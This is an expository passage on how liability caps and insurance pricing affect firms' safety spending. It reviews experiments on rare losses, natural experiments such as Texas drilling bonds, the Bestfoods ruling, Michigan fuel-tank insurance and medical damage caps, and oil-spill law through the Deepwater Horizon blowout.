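Most experiments on attitudes to rare losses study how people buy insurance rather than how they spend on precautions. An early example, *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), reports that people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. It considers two explanations. People may ignore any loss whose probability is below some threshold, or they may mind each additional dollar of loss less than the one before, which makes risking a large loss more attractive than paying a premium for sure.

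A later experiment with real money had the opposite result. Nearly all the subjects earned $60 in a quiz and then decided whether to insure it against a series of gambles, one of which would count. For a given expected loss and insurer's markup, they bought more insurance when the loss was less likely, so low probability alone doesn't always lead people to underinsure.

Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor (2019), in *Predicting Insurance Demand from Risk Attitudes*, found the opposite with 1,730 subjects, who chose what share of a modest loss to insure in twelve scenarios. They bought more insurance when the loss was more likely, although all seventeen models of choice in the study predicted they would insure a less likely loss at least as much. They also responded weakly to price. A standard model based on their choices between lotteries predicted more than six times the price sensitivity they showed.

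The difference may lie in the size of the losses. In the quiz experiment, less likely losses were also larger, because the expected loss stayed the same. Jaspersen and colleagues' scenarios differed only in probability and price. People may take a rare loss seriously if it is large enough. A ceiling would then be more damaging, because it limits the size of the firm's own loss. This is conjecture, because the experiments also differed in other ways.

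Averages can also hide large differences between people. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes an experiment with large stakes and very small probabilities, in which many subjects would pay nothing for insurance and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. Fewer refused to pay when the probability was uncertain. In *Insurance Decisionmaking for Rare Events*, Kunreuther and Pauly describe an online experiment on hurricane insurance in which participants were told the odds and the losses. Of these participants, 63% behaved consistently with expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice under risk.

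Experience can make people less cautious. *Dynamics in risk taking with a low-probability hazard* (Royal, 2017) found that subjects insured less often when they faced the same uncertain risk over several periods. They appeared to learn sensibly from what happened and did not give recent events undue weight. Other experiments have found that people who learn the odds from experience give rare events less weight than people who read a description of them.

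### Neglect without a ceiling

Managers who neglect rare losses could take less precaution even if their firm would have to pay for all the harm it caused. In the care model, managers who believe that a precaution prevents half as many accidents as it does will spend as though the ceiling were half as high. If they treat the chance of an accident as zero, they will spend nothing, however large the liability.

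If the owner of the gas-processing plant had to pay for all the harm from an explosion, the $10 million shutdown system would reduce its expected liability by $50 million. The owner would buy the system even if its managers thought the risk was a quarter of its true size. With a liability cap of $2.5 billion, the reduction would be only $12.5 million. The owner would still buy the system if its managers judged the risk correctly, but not if they thought it was half its true size. A cap that would otherwise be high enough can therefore be too low when managers underestimate the risk of rare losses.

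This complicates the evidence from real firms, because low spending on disaster prevention could be due to a cap, to neglect or to both. If managers ignore the risk altogether, raising the cap won't help, but a regulator can still require precautions. In *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, Hand and Kunreuther discuss another possible remedy, which is to present the risk over a longer period. For example, a 1% chance each year amounts to a 26% chance over 30 years.

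Insurance experiments are an imperfect guide to spending on precautions. Full insurance removes the buyer's own loss, so it appeals to people who dislike risk. Most safety measures leave some risk, and many of their benefits go to other people. Someone who insures against a rare loss may therefore be unwilling to pay to make it less likely.

### From students to firms

Accidents were far more likely in the Jena experiment than most industrial disasters are. A student who never paid for safety had about a 23% chance of causing an accident within five periods. If the odds had been a hundred times lower, the victim would have had to lose €500 instead of €5 for the safety payment to prevent the same expected loss. Experimenters can rarely impose losses that large, so they have to choose between realistic odds and realistic incentives.

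Students also decide alone and with their own money, while a large firm has engineers, lawyers and insurers to advise it. Angelova and colleagues point out that an individual's attitude to risk doesn't translate directly into a company's. Professional advice might make a firm less likely to overlook the risk of a rare accident, but it would also help the firm work out which precautions a liability cap makes unprofitable. The experiments are therefore more useful for testing whether an incentive can change behaviour than for estimating how much a particular cap would reduce a firm's safety spending.

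## Natural experiments: what firms did when their exposure changed

Several changes in American law have raised or lowered what some firms could lose from an accident while leaving similar firms unaffected. In most studies of these changes, firms did less harm the more they had to lose. The harms were leaks, spills and hospital injuries, all common enough to count. Some of the improvement came from careless firms leaving an industry. Studies of damage caps in medicine have produced conflicting results on whether caps make providers less careful.

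Most of these studies use difference-in-differences. The researcher measures how much accidents changed among the affected firms and subtracts the change among unaffected firms over the same years. If leaks fell by 30 per thousand tanks in a state that changed its law and by 10 per thousand in its neighbours, the researcher attributes the difference of 20 to the law. This is valid only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the new law.

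### Texas drillers and the bond requirement

The June 2001 Texas law that Boomhower studied required all oil and gas producers to post financial security, usually a bond, when they renewed their yearly operating licences. A partial requirement had applied since 1991. With a bond, an insurer or other backer promises to pay the state if the producer fails to plug its wells. The sums were small, with a producer of one to ten wells needing a bond of $25,000, according to McFarland's *RRC Sunset Review Part III*. But many producers were also small, and two-fifths had revenue of less than about $86,000 a year.

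The requirement took effect for each firm when its licence came up for renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. Boomhower writes in the *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* that the state regulator had assigned the renewal months and firms could not manipulate them. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of firms that already had bonds with that of similar firms that did not yet need them.

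Many small firms left the industry when the requirement took effect. About 9% of established producers left in the year before, 15% in that year and 5.5% in the year after. Among the smallest fifth, the share leaving rose from 16.5% to 28%, while among the largest fifth it stayed at 7%. Some of the small firms may have left only a little earlier than they would have anyway, since departures were unusually low afterwards.

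Small firms also produced about 5% less once they had bonds, and sold many of their leases (the rights to drill at particular sites). Among the smallest three-fifths of firms, 15.6% of leases were transferred in the year of the change, compared with 9% in nearby years. For their better leases, the figure rose from 3.9% to 12.8%. Boomhower found that most of the lost production went to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped, and its harm to the public may have exceeded its value.

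Environmental outcomes improved at the same time. Departing firms left behind about 16 orphan wells (unplugged wells with no solvent owner) a month before the requirement and about three a month afterwards. Violations of water protection and well-plugging rules fell by about 23% per lease. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69% per active drilling rig. When Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, the fall was 51%.

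### Better care or fewer careless firms

An industry can become safer without any firm in it becoming more careful. Suppose 100 drillers have one lease each. Eighty of them break a rule once a year and twenty break rules five times a year, for a total of 180 violations. If ten of the careless drillers sell their leases to careful ones, and no driller changes its behaviour, the total falls to 140. This 22% drop is about the same as the one in Texas.

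Violations in Texas fell both because drillers improved their practices and because the worst small drillers left, according to the American Economic Association. The orphan-well figures also combine the two effects. They compare firms that left before March 2003 with firms that left later. The later group had bonds, which gave them a reason to plug their wells, but firms able to obtain bonds were probably more careful or better funded to begin with.

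Raising exposure should improve the firms already in the industry if low exposure is what makes them careless. But if low exposure mainly keeps careless firms in business, raising it will help only if better firms can take over their work or the work is not worth doing. Texas had many larger drillers ready to buy good leases, but an industry with only a few specialised firms might lose some of its output instead.

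Wells can also move to financially weaker firms. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) found that low-revenue wells were especially likely to pass to low-revenue firms. About 8% of wells in the four states studied change operators in a typical year, so over a decade or two such sales can shift a large share of clean-up costs to firms that may never pay them.

### How much the Texas evidence can bear

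The Louisiana comparison makes it unlikely that a national change in the oil business caused the departures. Boomhower also checked the other rules that Texas introduced in 2001 and 2002 and found them mostly procedural. The cost of bonds is harder to rule out. According to the House Research Organization of the Texas legislature, supporters of a bill to loosen the bond requirement argued in 2003 that many small producers couldn't find reasonably priced bonds in the insurance market after the September 11 attacks. Some careful firms may have left for this reason. The Louisiana comparison doesn't settle this, because a tight insurance market would have hurt only the firms that needed bonds.

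The evidence on blowouts is the most relevant to severe accidents but also the weakest. Half of the blowout records had no drilling permit number, so Boomhower could not reliably match them to firms and used statewide totals. This leaves it unclear whether the fall in blowouts came from the small firms that the law affected most. Boomhower also measured the fall from June 2001, when the law passed, although no firm needed a bond under it until March 2002. Firms may have started preparing early, but something else could also have begun to reduce blowouts that summer.

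The response is surprisingly large given how little the bonds covered. Boomhower estimates that an orphan well does about $120,000 of damage on average, nearly all of it from the risk to groundwater. A $25,000 bond for as many as ten wells covers a small fraction of that. Insurers' screening of applicants may have mattered more than the bond amount. An insurer that might have to pay has reason to check a driller's record and finances before issuing a bond, and a driller that can't get one loses its licence.

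The bonds did not solve the problem of abandoned wells. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported in May that Texas had nearly 8,900 orphan wells, and that at least eight had burst with brine since the previous October. *Managing Environmental Liability* compared the bonds required in 13 states with what those states had spent on plugging orphan wells, and found that in 11 of them the bonds would not cover the average cost.

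### Strict liability for toxic spills

Raising liability can move dangerous work to firms that can't pay. In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company run by two of its former employees. Kepone dust covered the plant's floor, and fumes sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth only $32 at the time and never paid.

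Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, looked for signs of this behaviour across US states. Superfund, a 1980 federal law, made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up the worst contaminated sites. States passed their own laws for other sites, some making polluters strictly liable and others making them liable only if they were negligent. The number of states with strict liability rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 in 1995. Alberini and Austin compared states by the number of people injured in chemical spills at plants, an average of about 13 per state each year.

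Their answer depended on how they treated each state's decision to adopt strict liability.

| Treatment of the state's choice of law | Injuries under strict liability, compared with negligence |
|---|---|
| Unrelated to the state's spill problem | More than twice as many |
| Same, but allowing for lasting differences between states | About 40% more |
| Influenced by past spills and other state characteristics | About half as many |

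States that had already had many spills and injuries were more likely to adopt strict liability, so a simple comparison of states with and without it partly reflects differences that existed before the law. The first two results therefore may not mean that strict liability makes firms less careful. To correct for this, Alberini and Austin first estimated each state's probability of adopting strict liability, then used that probability in place of whether the state had actually adopted it.

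The correction is reasonable, but it assumes that the factors used only to predict adoption, including past injuries, have no separate effect on later injuries. That is hard to believe, because a state with old plants and dangerous industries will probably have many spills both before and after it changes its law. A simpler check found a smaller effect. Within states that had strict liability, injuries fell by about 2% for each year since adoption, or about 10% over five years.

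The results on plant size are more relevant to firms with too little to lose. In states with strict liability, a 1% increase in the number of plants with fewer than 20 employees was associated with a 1.24% increase in injuries, while the number of larger plants made no measurable difference. In states with negligence rules, injuries instead rose by 1.73% for each 1% increase in the number of larger plants. Alberini and Austin conclude that strict liability may have led large companies to hand risky work to small ones.

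This pattern has other explanations. Strict liability may have made large plants safer even if no work moved to small ones, since large firms can pay damages and so have a reason to take care. Small plants would then account for a larger share of the remaining injuries. The study also measures plant size by number of workers rather than by the owner's assets, and a plant with 15 workers may belong to a rich company. Because the study did not observe transfers of work, it shows only that the Kepone case could be part of a wider pattern.

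### Parent companies and their subsidiaries

A 1998 Supreme Court ruling, *United States v. Bestfoods*, reduced what many parent companies could lose under Superfund. Love Canal, the New York site whose contamination led Congress to pass that law, cost $400 million to clean up. If a subsidiary worth $50 million left a site that expensive, the ruling would affect whether its parent owed the other $350 million.

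Before the ruling, a parent in seven of the eleven regional federal appeals circuits could be liable if it controlled its subsidiary or had the power to do so. In the other four, the parent was liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for example through fraud. The Supreme Court rejected the broader tests and held that a parent was liable only for that kind of abuse or if it had operated the polluting plant itself. The ruling lowered the exposure of parents in the seven circuits and changed little in the other four.

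Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used the split to study pollution from 1994 to 2003. The plants they studied belonged to nearly 7,000 parent companies and had to report to the EPA how many pounds of each listed chemical they released. Akey and Appel compared plants that had the same parent or used the same chemicals but were in different groups of circuits. In the five years after the ruling, plants in the seven circuits increased the pollution they put into the ground by 5% to 9% relative to the others.

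The increase appears to come from companies taking less care. Affected plants became 15% to 17% less likely to change their equipment or production processes to reduce pollution. Akey and Appel found no measurable change in cheaper measures, such as better record-keeping, or in output or employment. They also found no sign that companies had moved production between plants. This makes the study better evidence of changed care than the Texas one, where the mix of firms also changed.

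The increase was concentrated where limiting the parent's liability would matter most. It came mainly from subsidiaries in poor financial health, which were more likely to leave their parents with a bill. Parents that were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities also accounted for much of it. Investors seem to have recognized the value of limiting parents' liability, since shares in the most exposed parents rose about 1% more than expected around the Supreme Court hearing.

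The effect is small considering that the ruling could save a parent hundreds of millions of dollars. One reason is that the ruling mattered only if a subsidiary became insolvent, which most parents would have thought unlikely. Another law also still regulated waste disposal at working plants and allowed the EPA to order clean-ups before a plant closed, so the ruling removed only part of the pressure to limit pollution.

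The data have some weaknesses. Companies report their own emissions, although the EPA audits them and can punish false reports. About 85% of the observations showed no ground pollution, so the average increase comes from a minority of plants and chemicals. The plants in the seven circuits had also done more to reduce pollution before the ruling. Weaker liability protection for parent companies should produce that pattern, but it means the two groups differed at the start.

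The Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries* reports a much larger difference. Each extra layer of subsidiaries at a chemical company was associated with a 39% increase in toxic emissions. But companies choose their own structures, and having the dirtiest operations may lead some to add layers. The Supreme Court's ruling provides a better estimate because companies did not choose which circuits it would affect.

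### Fuel tanks and the price of insurance

Underground fuel tanks provide evidence on what happens when insurance becomes sensitive to risk. Tanks at petrol stations and other sites can leak and contaminate drinking water. Federal rules issued in 1988 required most owners to be able to pay for leaks, either by buying at least $1 million of private cover or by joining a state fund with similar cover. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds, paid for largely by a tax on fuel. Such funds typically charged owners about $100 per tank each year, whether the tank was new or badly corroded.

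By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in Michigan with those in the other two states over 14 years, using records of about 236,000 tanks.

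Private insurers charged much more for dangerous tanks. In 1997, cover for a typical system of three new fibreglass tanks cost between $825 and $1,350. For a system from 1975 with bare steel tanks and no protection against rust, two insurers charged $3,800 and $5,610, and a third refused to cover it. One major insurer also charged 10% to 20% more for stations with a past leak.

These differences were large enough to change which tank an owner should buy. Double-walled steel and fibreglass tanks cost about $2,600 to $3,000 more than basic single-walled steel tanks. At one insurer's rates, double walls would save an owner more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, after allowing for interest. An owner in a state fund paid the same fee for either tank.

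After Michigan switched, the share of its tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% relative to the other two states, mainly because owners closed or replaced old tanks before they leaked. Yin and colleagues estimate that this prevented more than 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs. Owners who replaced tanks were taking more care, but a closed tank may mean that a station shut or reduced its business, so this result, too, may partly reflect a change in the makeup of the industry.

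Only one state switched, so any other change in Michigan at the same time could have affected the result. Michigan probably didn't switch because it expected fewer leaks, since a study at the time predicted more than 3,000 new claims by the end of 1998. Owners with private insurance also had a reason to hide leaks, because a reported leak would raise their premiums. Yin and colleagues think this was rare. Failing to report a leak could cost $11,000 a day, Michigan inspected 30% to 40% of its tanks each year, and buyers usually tested a site for leaks before purchase.

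The study shows that insurance weakens care less when the premium depends on the risk. It doesn't show what happens when a ceiling rises or falls, because the switch left the required cover at $1 million. A typical clean-up cost $125,000, well below the insurance limit, so the insurer had good reason to care about nearly every leak, and the study provides little evidence about harm above the limit. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) add in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that insurance can work where fines don't, because small tank owners can escape a fine through bankruptcy.

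### Damage caps in medicine

Medicine provides the most direct tests of a statutory cap. Many American states cap what a patient can recover from a negligent doctor or hospital for pain and suffering, though usually not for lost earnings or medical bills. In 2003, Texas capped a doctor's liability for pain and suffering at $250,000.

Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, studied five states that introduced liability caps between 2003 and 2005. They used hospital records to count injuries that good care can usually prevent, such as those from objects left inside patients after surgery. These injuries gradually became more common in the five states relative to states that had not changed their rules. The increase included injuries that seldom lead to a lawsuit, such as bloodstream infections from catheters.

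Zabinski and Black propose that the threat of lawsuits encourages hospitals to invest in safety generally, and that caps weaken this incentive. A gradual change fits this explanation, because the effects of cutting training or staff may take years to appear. But an increase in injuries that rarely lead to lawsuits could also mean that something else was making hospitals in these states less safe. The measures come from billing records, so changes in how hospitals record injuries could also affect them.

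Other studies have produced different results. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) found no evidence that care got worse after states capped damages, but it did find signs of improvement where courts began to hold doctors to a higher standard of care. This suggests that under a negligence rule, the standard doctors must meet may matter more than the damages they owe for failing to meet it.

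In *First Do No Harm?* (2008), Currie and MacLeod examined millions of American births and found that caps on damages increased complications during labour. Another reform reduced complications by limiting the rule that one defendant could have to pay for the faults of all the others, so that each defendant's payment depended more on its own conduct. Both results fit the idea that people take more care when they bear more of the harm they cause.

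Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied American military hospitals, where active-duty soldiers can't sue over negligent care but their families can. Immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5% without measurably harming patients. This is evidence against a strong effect of liability on safety, since immunity is a bigger change than a cap. However, the government pays when families sue, so military doctors have little of their own money at stake with any patient.

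Civilian doctors are also partly protected, because their insurers pay most claims and often set premiums by specialty and location instead of by each doctor's record. A cap may therefore change the premium of every surgeon in a state without much reducing any one surgeon's incentive to be careful. This could explain why the effect of a cap is harder to find in medicine than the effect of risk-based premiums on fuel tanks.

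### Comparing the changes

The studies concern different kinds of limits, and the differences matter more than the average result.

| Study | What changed | Main result | Source of the change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boomhower | A bond slightly raised the money available for claims | Fewer orphan wells, violations and blowouts | Care and composition |
| Alberini and Austin | Strict liability replaced negligence | About half as many injuries, after correcting for adoption | Unclear |
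| Akey and Appel | Claimants could reach fewer parent companies' assets | 5% to 9% more ground pollution | Mainly care |
| Yin and colleagues | Premiums began to reflect risk | Over 20% fewer leaking tanks | Mainly newer tanks, some closures |
| Zabinski and Black | A cap on damages for pain and suffering | More preventable injuries | Probably care |

The evidence is strongest for limits that come from a firm's assets and for insurance whose terms don't reflect risk, and weaker for statutory caps. Only the medical studies test a cap directly, and that cap is a partial one under negligence, where economic models predict a weaker effect than under strict liability. A cap on all damages for a strictly liable firm could have a larger effect, but none of these studies tested one.

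All the studies also used proxies for safety spending. Akey and Appel's count of changes to equipment and processes comes closest to a direct measure.

### From frequent harms to rare ones

None of these studies observed a catastrophe, but some of the firms in them could have caused far more harm than they could pay for. Boomhower values the contamination of one water source at about $4.3 million and estimates that an orphan well has a chance of about 2% or more of causing it over ten years. For a driller with revenue of $86,000 a year, that loss equals about 50 years of revenue. The economic models depend on the size of the harm relative to the ceiling, so a small driller's position resembles that of a firm worth $1 billion that could cause a $50 billion disaster.

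The two firms would still differ, because a billion-dollar firm has engineers, lawyers, a valuable reputation and probably a regulator that watches it closely. The largest Texas drillers barely reacted to the bond requirement, but their response doesn't show that large firms ignore liability, because the requirement hardly changed what they could lose. The *Bestfoods* ruling is better evidence about large firms because it changed their exposure too. Akey and Appel found that pollution increased especially at plants with publicly traded parents.

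Insurance is also less effective at preventing rare disasters. Insurers could price coverage for fuel tanks well because thousands had leaked, and the records showed that old bare steel tanks were dangerous. An insurer covering an accident that has never happened has no such records, so it may charge careful and careless firms much the same, as the state funds did. The Michigan result should therefore apply best to disasters whose causes insurers can recognise from common accidents.

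A premium also turns an uncertain future loss into a yearly bill. Managers who would ignore a 1% chance of disaster may still replace a tank to save a few hundred dollars in premiums. Raising a liability cap doesn't create a yearly bill unless the firm buys more insurance. The responses in Michigan, and perhaps in Texas, may therefore be larger than a higher cap alone would produce. Akey and Appel's study partly avoids this problem because it didn't depend on a change in premiums, and it found a much smaller effect.

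These studies could understate how much a ceiling affects precautions meant only for the worst accidents. They count leaks and violations, which would not increase if a firm neglected a measure like the gas plant's buffer zone. A double-walled tank, by contrast, prevents small leaks as well as those that ruin a town's water supply, so a firm that pays only for small leaks still has a reason to buy one.

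These studies help predict the direction of the effect on rare disasters, but not its size. Evidence on how tanker owners responded to the 1990 oil spill law, and on the effects of a 1994 law protecting makers of small aircraft, concerns more serious accidents, but there are fewer of them to compare.

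## Oil spills: tanker limits and the offshore drilling cap

Congress sharply raised the liability of tanker owners in 1990, a year after the Exxon Valdez spill in Alaska. Over the next six years, tankers and barges spilled much less oil in American waters, and large oil companies did more of their own shipping instead of leaving it to carriers with few assets to lose. The same law capped an offshore driller's liability for damages at $75 million. Some economists blamed that cap for the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010. But the cap did not limit BP's liability for clean-up costs and fines, which ran to billions of dollars, so it can only partly explain the blowout.

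### The Oil Pollution Act of 1990

The Act makes the owner and operator of a tanker strictly liable for a spill. At an offshore well, the holder of the lease or drilling permit is liable, even if a contractor does the drilling. Under this arrangement, which lawyers call channelling, victims know whom to sue, and the firm that pays them can try to recover money from its contractors. The owner of a tanker's cargo is not liable under the Act, so an oil company that hires an independent carrier owes nothing under it for the carrier's spills.

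The Act separates the removal costs of containing and cleaning up the oil from damages, which include lost income and harm to property and wildlife. A tanker's limit covers both. For large tankers, it was originally $1,200 per gross ton (a measure of a ship's internal volume) or $10 million, whichever was more. Before the Act, the rate was $150 per ton. An offshore driller's $75 million limit covered only damages, and its liability for removal costs was unlimited.

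The offshore limit stayed at $75 million until 2015, by which time inflation had cut its value by more than two-fifths. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) then raised it to $133.65 million under a rule issued the month before (BOEM, 2014). BOEM (2023) set the current limit of $167,806,900, effective in May of that year. According to a press notice from BOEM (2023), this was the largest increase possible without new legislation, and the bureau must update the limit for inflation at least every three years. BOEM's *Published Rules*, which lists rules through May 2026, shows no later increase. For tankers, Congress raised the rate in 2006 to $1,900 per ton for double-hulled ships and $3,000 for single-hulled ones. The Coast Guard's *Consumer Price Index Adjustments of Oil Pollution Act of 1990 Limits* justifies later increases as necessary to preserve the law's "deterrent effect".

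A firm loses its liability limit if gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of federal safety rules caused the spill. *Deepwater Drilling* (Cohen, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2011) argues that the last exception is very broad because many spills are likely to involve some violation. Above the limit, the Act therefore works more like a negligence rule than strict liability.

A federal spill fund pays up to $1 billion per spill for removal and for damages that the liable firm doesn't cover. Its money has come mainly from a tax on each barrel of oil, which careful and careless firms pay at the same rate.

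Firms must also prove that they can pay. A tanker owner needs cover equal to the ship's liability limit, and most owners get it from mutual insurers called P&I clubs. An offshore driller has to show that it can pay between $35 million and $150 million, depending on the largest spill its wells could cause. A driller with ten wells has to meet only the requirement for the most dangerous one. As Cohen and colleagues point out, a firm worth $50 million could meet the lowest requirement and still be unable to pay $75 million in damages.

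States can set higher liability limits or none. *Liability and Organizational Choice* (Brooks, 2002) lists 23 coastal states with their own spill laws. Twenty of them set no limit on liability for harm to natural resources, though several limited clean-up costs. On the Gulf coast, Texas and Florida have strict liability with no cap on damages, while victims in Alabama and Mississippi must prove negligence. Louisiana copied the federal cap. Its cap matters more than most states' caps would because so much drilling takes place off its coast.

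### The international tanker conventions

Most other shipping countries belong to conventions that also make tanker owners strictly liable up to a limit. The United States never joined, partly because the conventions would have overridden state laws that set no limit on liability.

| | US tankers | US offshore wells | Tankers under the conventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liable party | Owner and operator | Lease or permit holder | Registered owner |
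| What the limit covers | Removal costs and damages | Damages only | Removal costs and damages |
| Size of the limit | Originally $1,200 per gross ton | Originally $75 million, now $167.8 million | Up to about $125 million, depending on the ship |
| What lifts it | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a safety violation | The same | Intent, or recklessness by an owner who knew such damage was likely |
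| Who pays above it | Federal fund, up to $1 billion per spill | The same | International funds, bringing the total to as much as $1 billion or so |

The main difference is how hard it is to lift the limit. Under the conventions, an owner whose crew was grossly negligent normally keeps the limit, so it is close to absolute. Companies that receive oil by sea pay into the international funds in proportion to the amount they receive. The funds give victims a more certain source of money, but a company that chooses safer tankers pays no less into them.

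### Spills after 1990

Brooks reproduces yearly figures for oil spilled by tankers and tank barges in the United States. The table averages them over three periods.

| Period | Oil spilled per year | Spills per year | Average spill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 to 1988 | 3.8 million gallons | 823 | 4,600 gallons |
| 1989 and 1990 | 9.0 million gallons | 705 | 12,800 gallons |
| 1991 to 1996 | 0.8 million gallons | 525 | 1,600 gallons |

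Annual totals depend heavily on one or two accidents. The Exxon Valdez alone accounts for about nine-tenths of the oil spilled in 1989. But the drop in oil spilled after 1990 was probably not luck, because every year from 1991 to 1996 had a lower total than any of the previous eleven years. If the seventeen years were in random order, the six lowest totals would all come last about once in 12,000 times. The number of spills is weaker evidence, because it had already almost halved between 1980 and 1989.

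The cause of the fall in spills is harder to identify. The Act also required new tankers to have double hulls, which can keep oil in after a minor collision or grounding, and it phased out most single-hulled tankers by 2010. Double hulls can't explain the early fall, however, because spills were lowest in 1991 and 1992, when few double-hulled tankers were in service. The new proof-of-funds requirement can't explain it either, because the old one remained in force until 1994. Traffic didn't decline enough to explain it. Shipments of crude oil between American ports fell by about 30% between 1989 and 1996, much less than the volume spilled did, and imports rose.

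Higher liability took effect at once, so its timing fits better. Oil companies also began to inspect the tankers they hired much more thoroughly, which may have been a response to liability. But the Exxon Valdez disaster had frightened the industry before the law changed. Exxon paid about $2 billion for restoration and over $300 million in private settlements under the old law, and those payments might have persuaded other companies to take more care even without a new law.

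Large tanker spills have also become much rarer in the rest of the world since the 1980s, including in countries where the conventions limit liability. Better ships, navigation and inspections therefore probably explain much of the long-run decline. Liability may have sped up the decline in the United States, but the spill figures can't show by how much.

### Why oil companies shipped more of their own oil

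Many people in the industry had expected higher liability to make spills more likely. The association of independent tanker owners told Congress in 1989 that unlimited liability would drive away responsible firms and leave the trade to single-ship companies with few assets. President George H. W. Bush expressed a similar concern when he signed the Act. Earlier research gave this prediction some support. Brooks cites Ringleb and Wiggins, who estimated that firms' efforts to avoid liability for slow-acting hazards had raised the number of small American corporations by about 20%.

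In oil shipping, by contrast, large companies took on more of the work. About twenty of the largest oil companies carried 29% of the crude oil shipped between American ports in 1989, 62% in 1990 and 67% in 1996. They also began to carry more of the country's gasoline and heating oil. The amount of crude that large companies carried on American tankers rose by 114%, while in Britain, where the law hadn't changed, the amount they carried rose by 12% in 1990 and fell back the next year.

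Brooks explains this with a simple model. A shipping job is worth 100 if all goes well and nothing if there is a spill, which does 1,000 of damage. Taking little care costs 2 and leaves a 2% chance of a spill. Taking more care costs 10 and leaves a 1% chance. The oil company can pay for the whole spill, but an independent carrier has only 500. The company may have to pay what the carrier can't, and q is the chance that it will. This is a form of vicarious liability (liability for someone else's conduct). The table shows the two firms' combined expected profit.

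| Who ships the oil | Damage of 1,000 | Damage of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Oil company, little care | 76 | 56 |
| Oil company, more care | 79 | 69 |
| Carrier, little care | 86 − 10q | 86 − 30q |
| Carrier, more care | 84 − 5q | 84 − 15q |

If the company ships its own oil, it takes more care and expects to make 79. If q is zero, hiring the carrier is worth 86, because victims bear about half of the damage. As q rises, the carrier's carelessness costs the company more. Once q passes 40%, the company would prefer the carrier to take more care, but it can't observe how careful the carrier is.

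The company can't solve this by paying a bonus for every job without a spill. Taking little care saves the carrier 8 and adds only about 5 to its own expected losses, since it can never lose more than its 500. To change the carrier's choice, the bonus would have to be about 300, three times what the job is worth. The company therefore keeps hiring a careless carrier until q reaches 70%, then ships the oil itself. If the damage from a spill doubles to 2,000, the company stops hiring the carrier at 57%.

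More liability discourages contracting out only when the company is fairly likely to have to pay what the carrier can't. Brooks concludes that it does so whenever q is above zero, but the example doesn't support so broad a claim. If q is 30%, hiring the carrier is worth 4 more than shipping in-house when the damage is 1,000, and 8 more when it is 2,000. In this example, a careless carrier doubles the chance of a spill, so the company will hire one, however large the damage, unless it expects to pay at least half of what the carrier can't.

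Oil companies had some reason to expect this. Florida and several other states extended liability to cargo owners, and a spill could hurt an oil company's reputation no matter who owned the ship. Courts could also hold a company liable for a contractor it controlled. In one earlier case, the court's evidence of control included safety manuals that Standard Oil had given its contractor. Two companies described motives much like those in the model. ARCO cited the benefits of control when it announced that it would carry all its own oil, and Chevron told Brooks that managing its own transport was the best way to reduce its risk of liability.

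This may also explain why the earlier research on slow-acting hazards found the opposite. People notice an oil spill at once, and investigators can easily trace the cargo to its owner. By the time a chemical makes workers ill, the small firm that exposed them may have closed, and its former customers may be hard to identify.

The timing is a problem for Brooks's explanation. The Act became law on 18 August 1990. If the large companies had kept their old share until that day and then carried every barrel for the rest of the year, their share for 1990 would have been only about 55%. Their share must have begun rising before the law passed, perhaps because of the Exxon Valdez or because they expected new laws. Their share of American tanker capacity was 31% in both 1989 and 1991, and didn't reach 42% until 1996. They may have chartered ships in the meantime, or the way shipping records listed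 operators may have changed.

The result also depends heavily on one route. About two-thirds of the oil in these figures came from Alaska, where oil producers could easily run their own tankers. Shipping more oil also did not mean accepting more liability, because many companies moved their tankers into separate subsidiaries, often with unrelated names. Texaco took its name off its 31 tankers. Even without an outside carrier, a subsidiary can protect its parent's assets, as the *Bestfoods* ruling later showed for chemical plants.

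Independent carriers kept serving the American trade, although several had announced that they would leave. The routes were too valuable to give up, and the new law raised the carriers' costs only modestly. A report for the Department of Energy found almost no change in the American business of 25 well-known independent companies. Some owners put off the new proof-of-funds requirement by changing a ship's operator and applying again under the old rules. The Coast Guard received 615 new applications in December 1994, as the deadline arrived, compared with about 124 in a normal month.

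### The Deepwater Horizon blowout

After the blowout in April 2010, nearly five million barrels of oil escaped from BP's Macondo well over 87 days. By the end of the year BP estimated its costs at $40.9 billion, and by 2018 its estimate had risen to about $65 billion, more than 800 times the $75 million cap.

When BP waived its cap, it may have expected to lose the protection anyway, and in 2014 a federal judge did find the company grossly negligent. Its two partners in the well, Anadarko and MOEX, did not waive their caps. BP also had a precedent of sorts in the Exxon Valdez spill. Insurers later argued that Exxon had spent more on that cleanup than the law required, to protect its image.

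BP would have owed billions of dollars even with the $75 million cap, because the cap excludes clean-up costs and fines. BP's response and clean-up cost about $14 billion. Cohen and colleagues estimated that fines under the Clean Water Act, which charges polluters by the barrel, could range from $5.5 billion to $21.5 billion. Clean-up costs and the lowest of these fines add up to about 30% of BP's eventual bill, while $75 million is about 0.1% of it. Gross negligence can also lift the cap, so it limits liability much less than a flat $75 million limit would.

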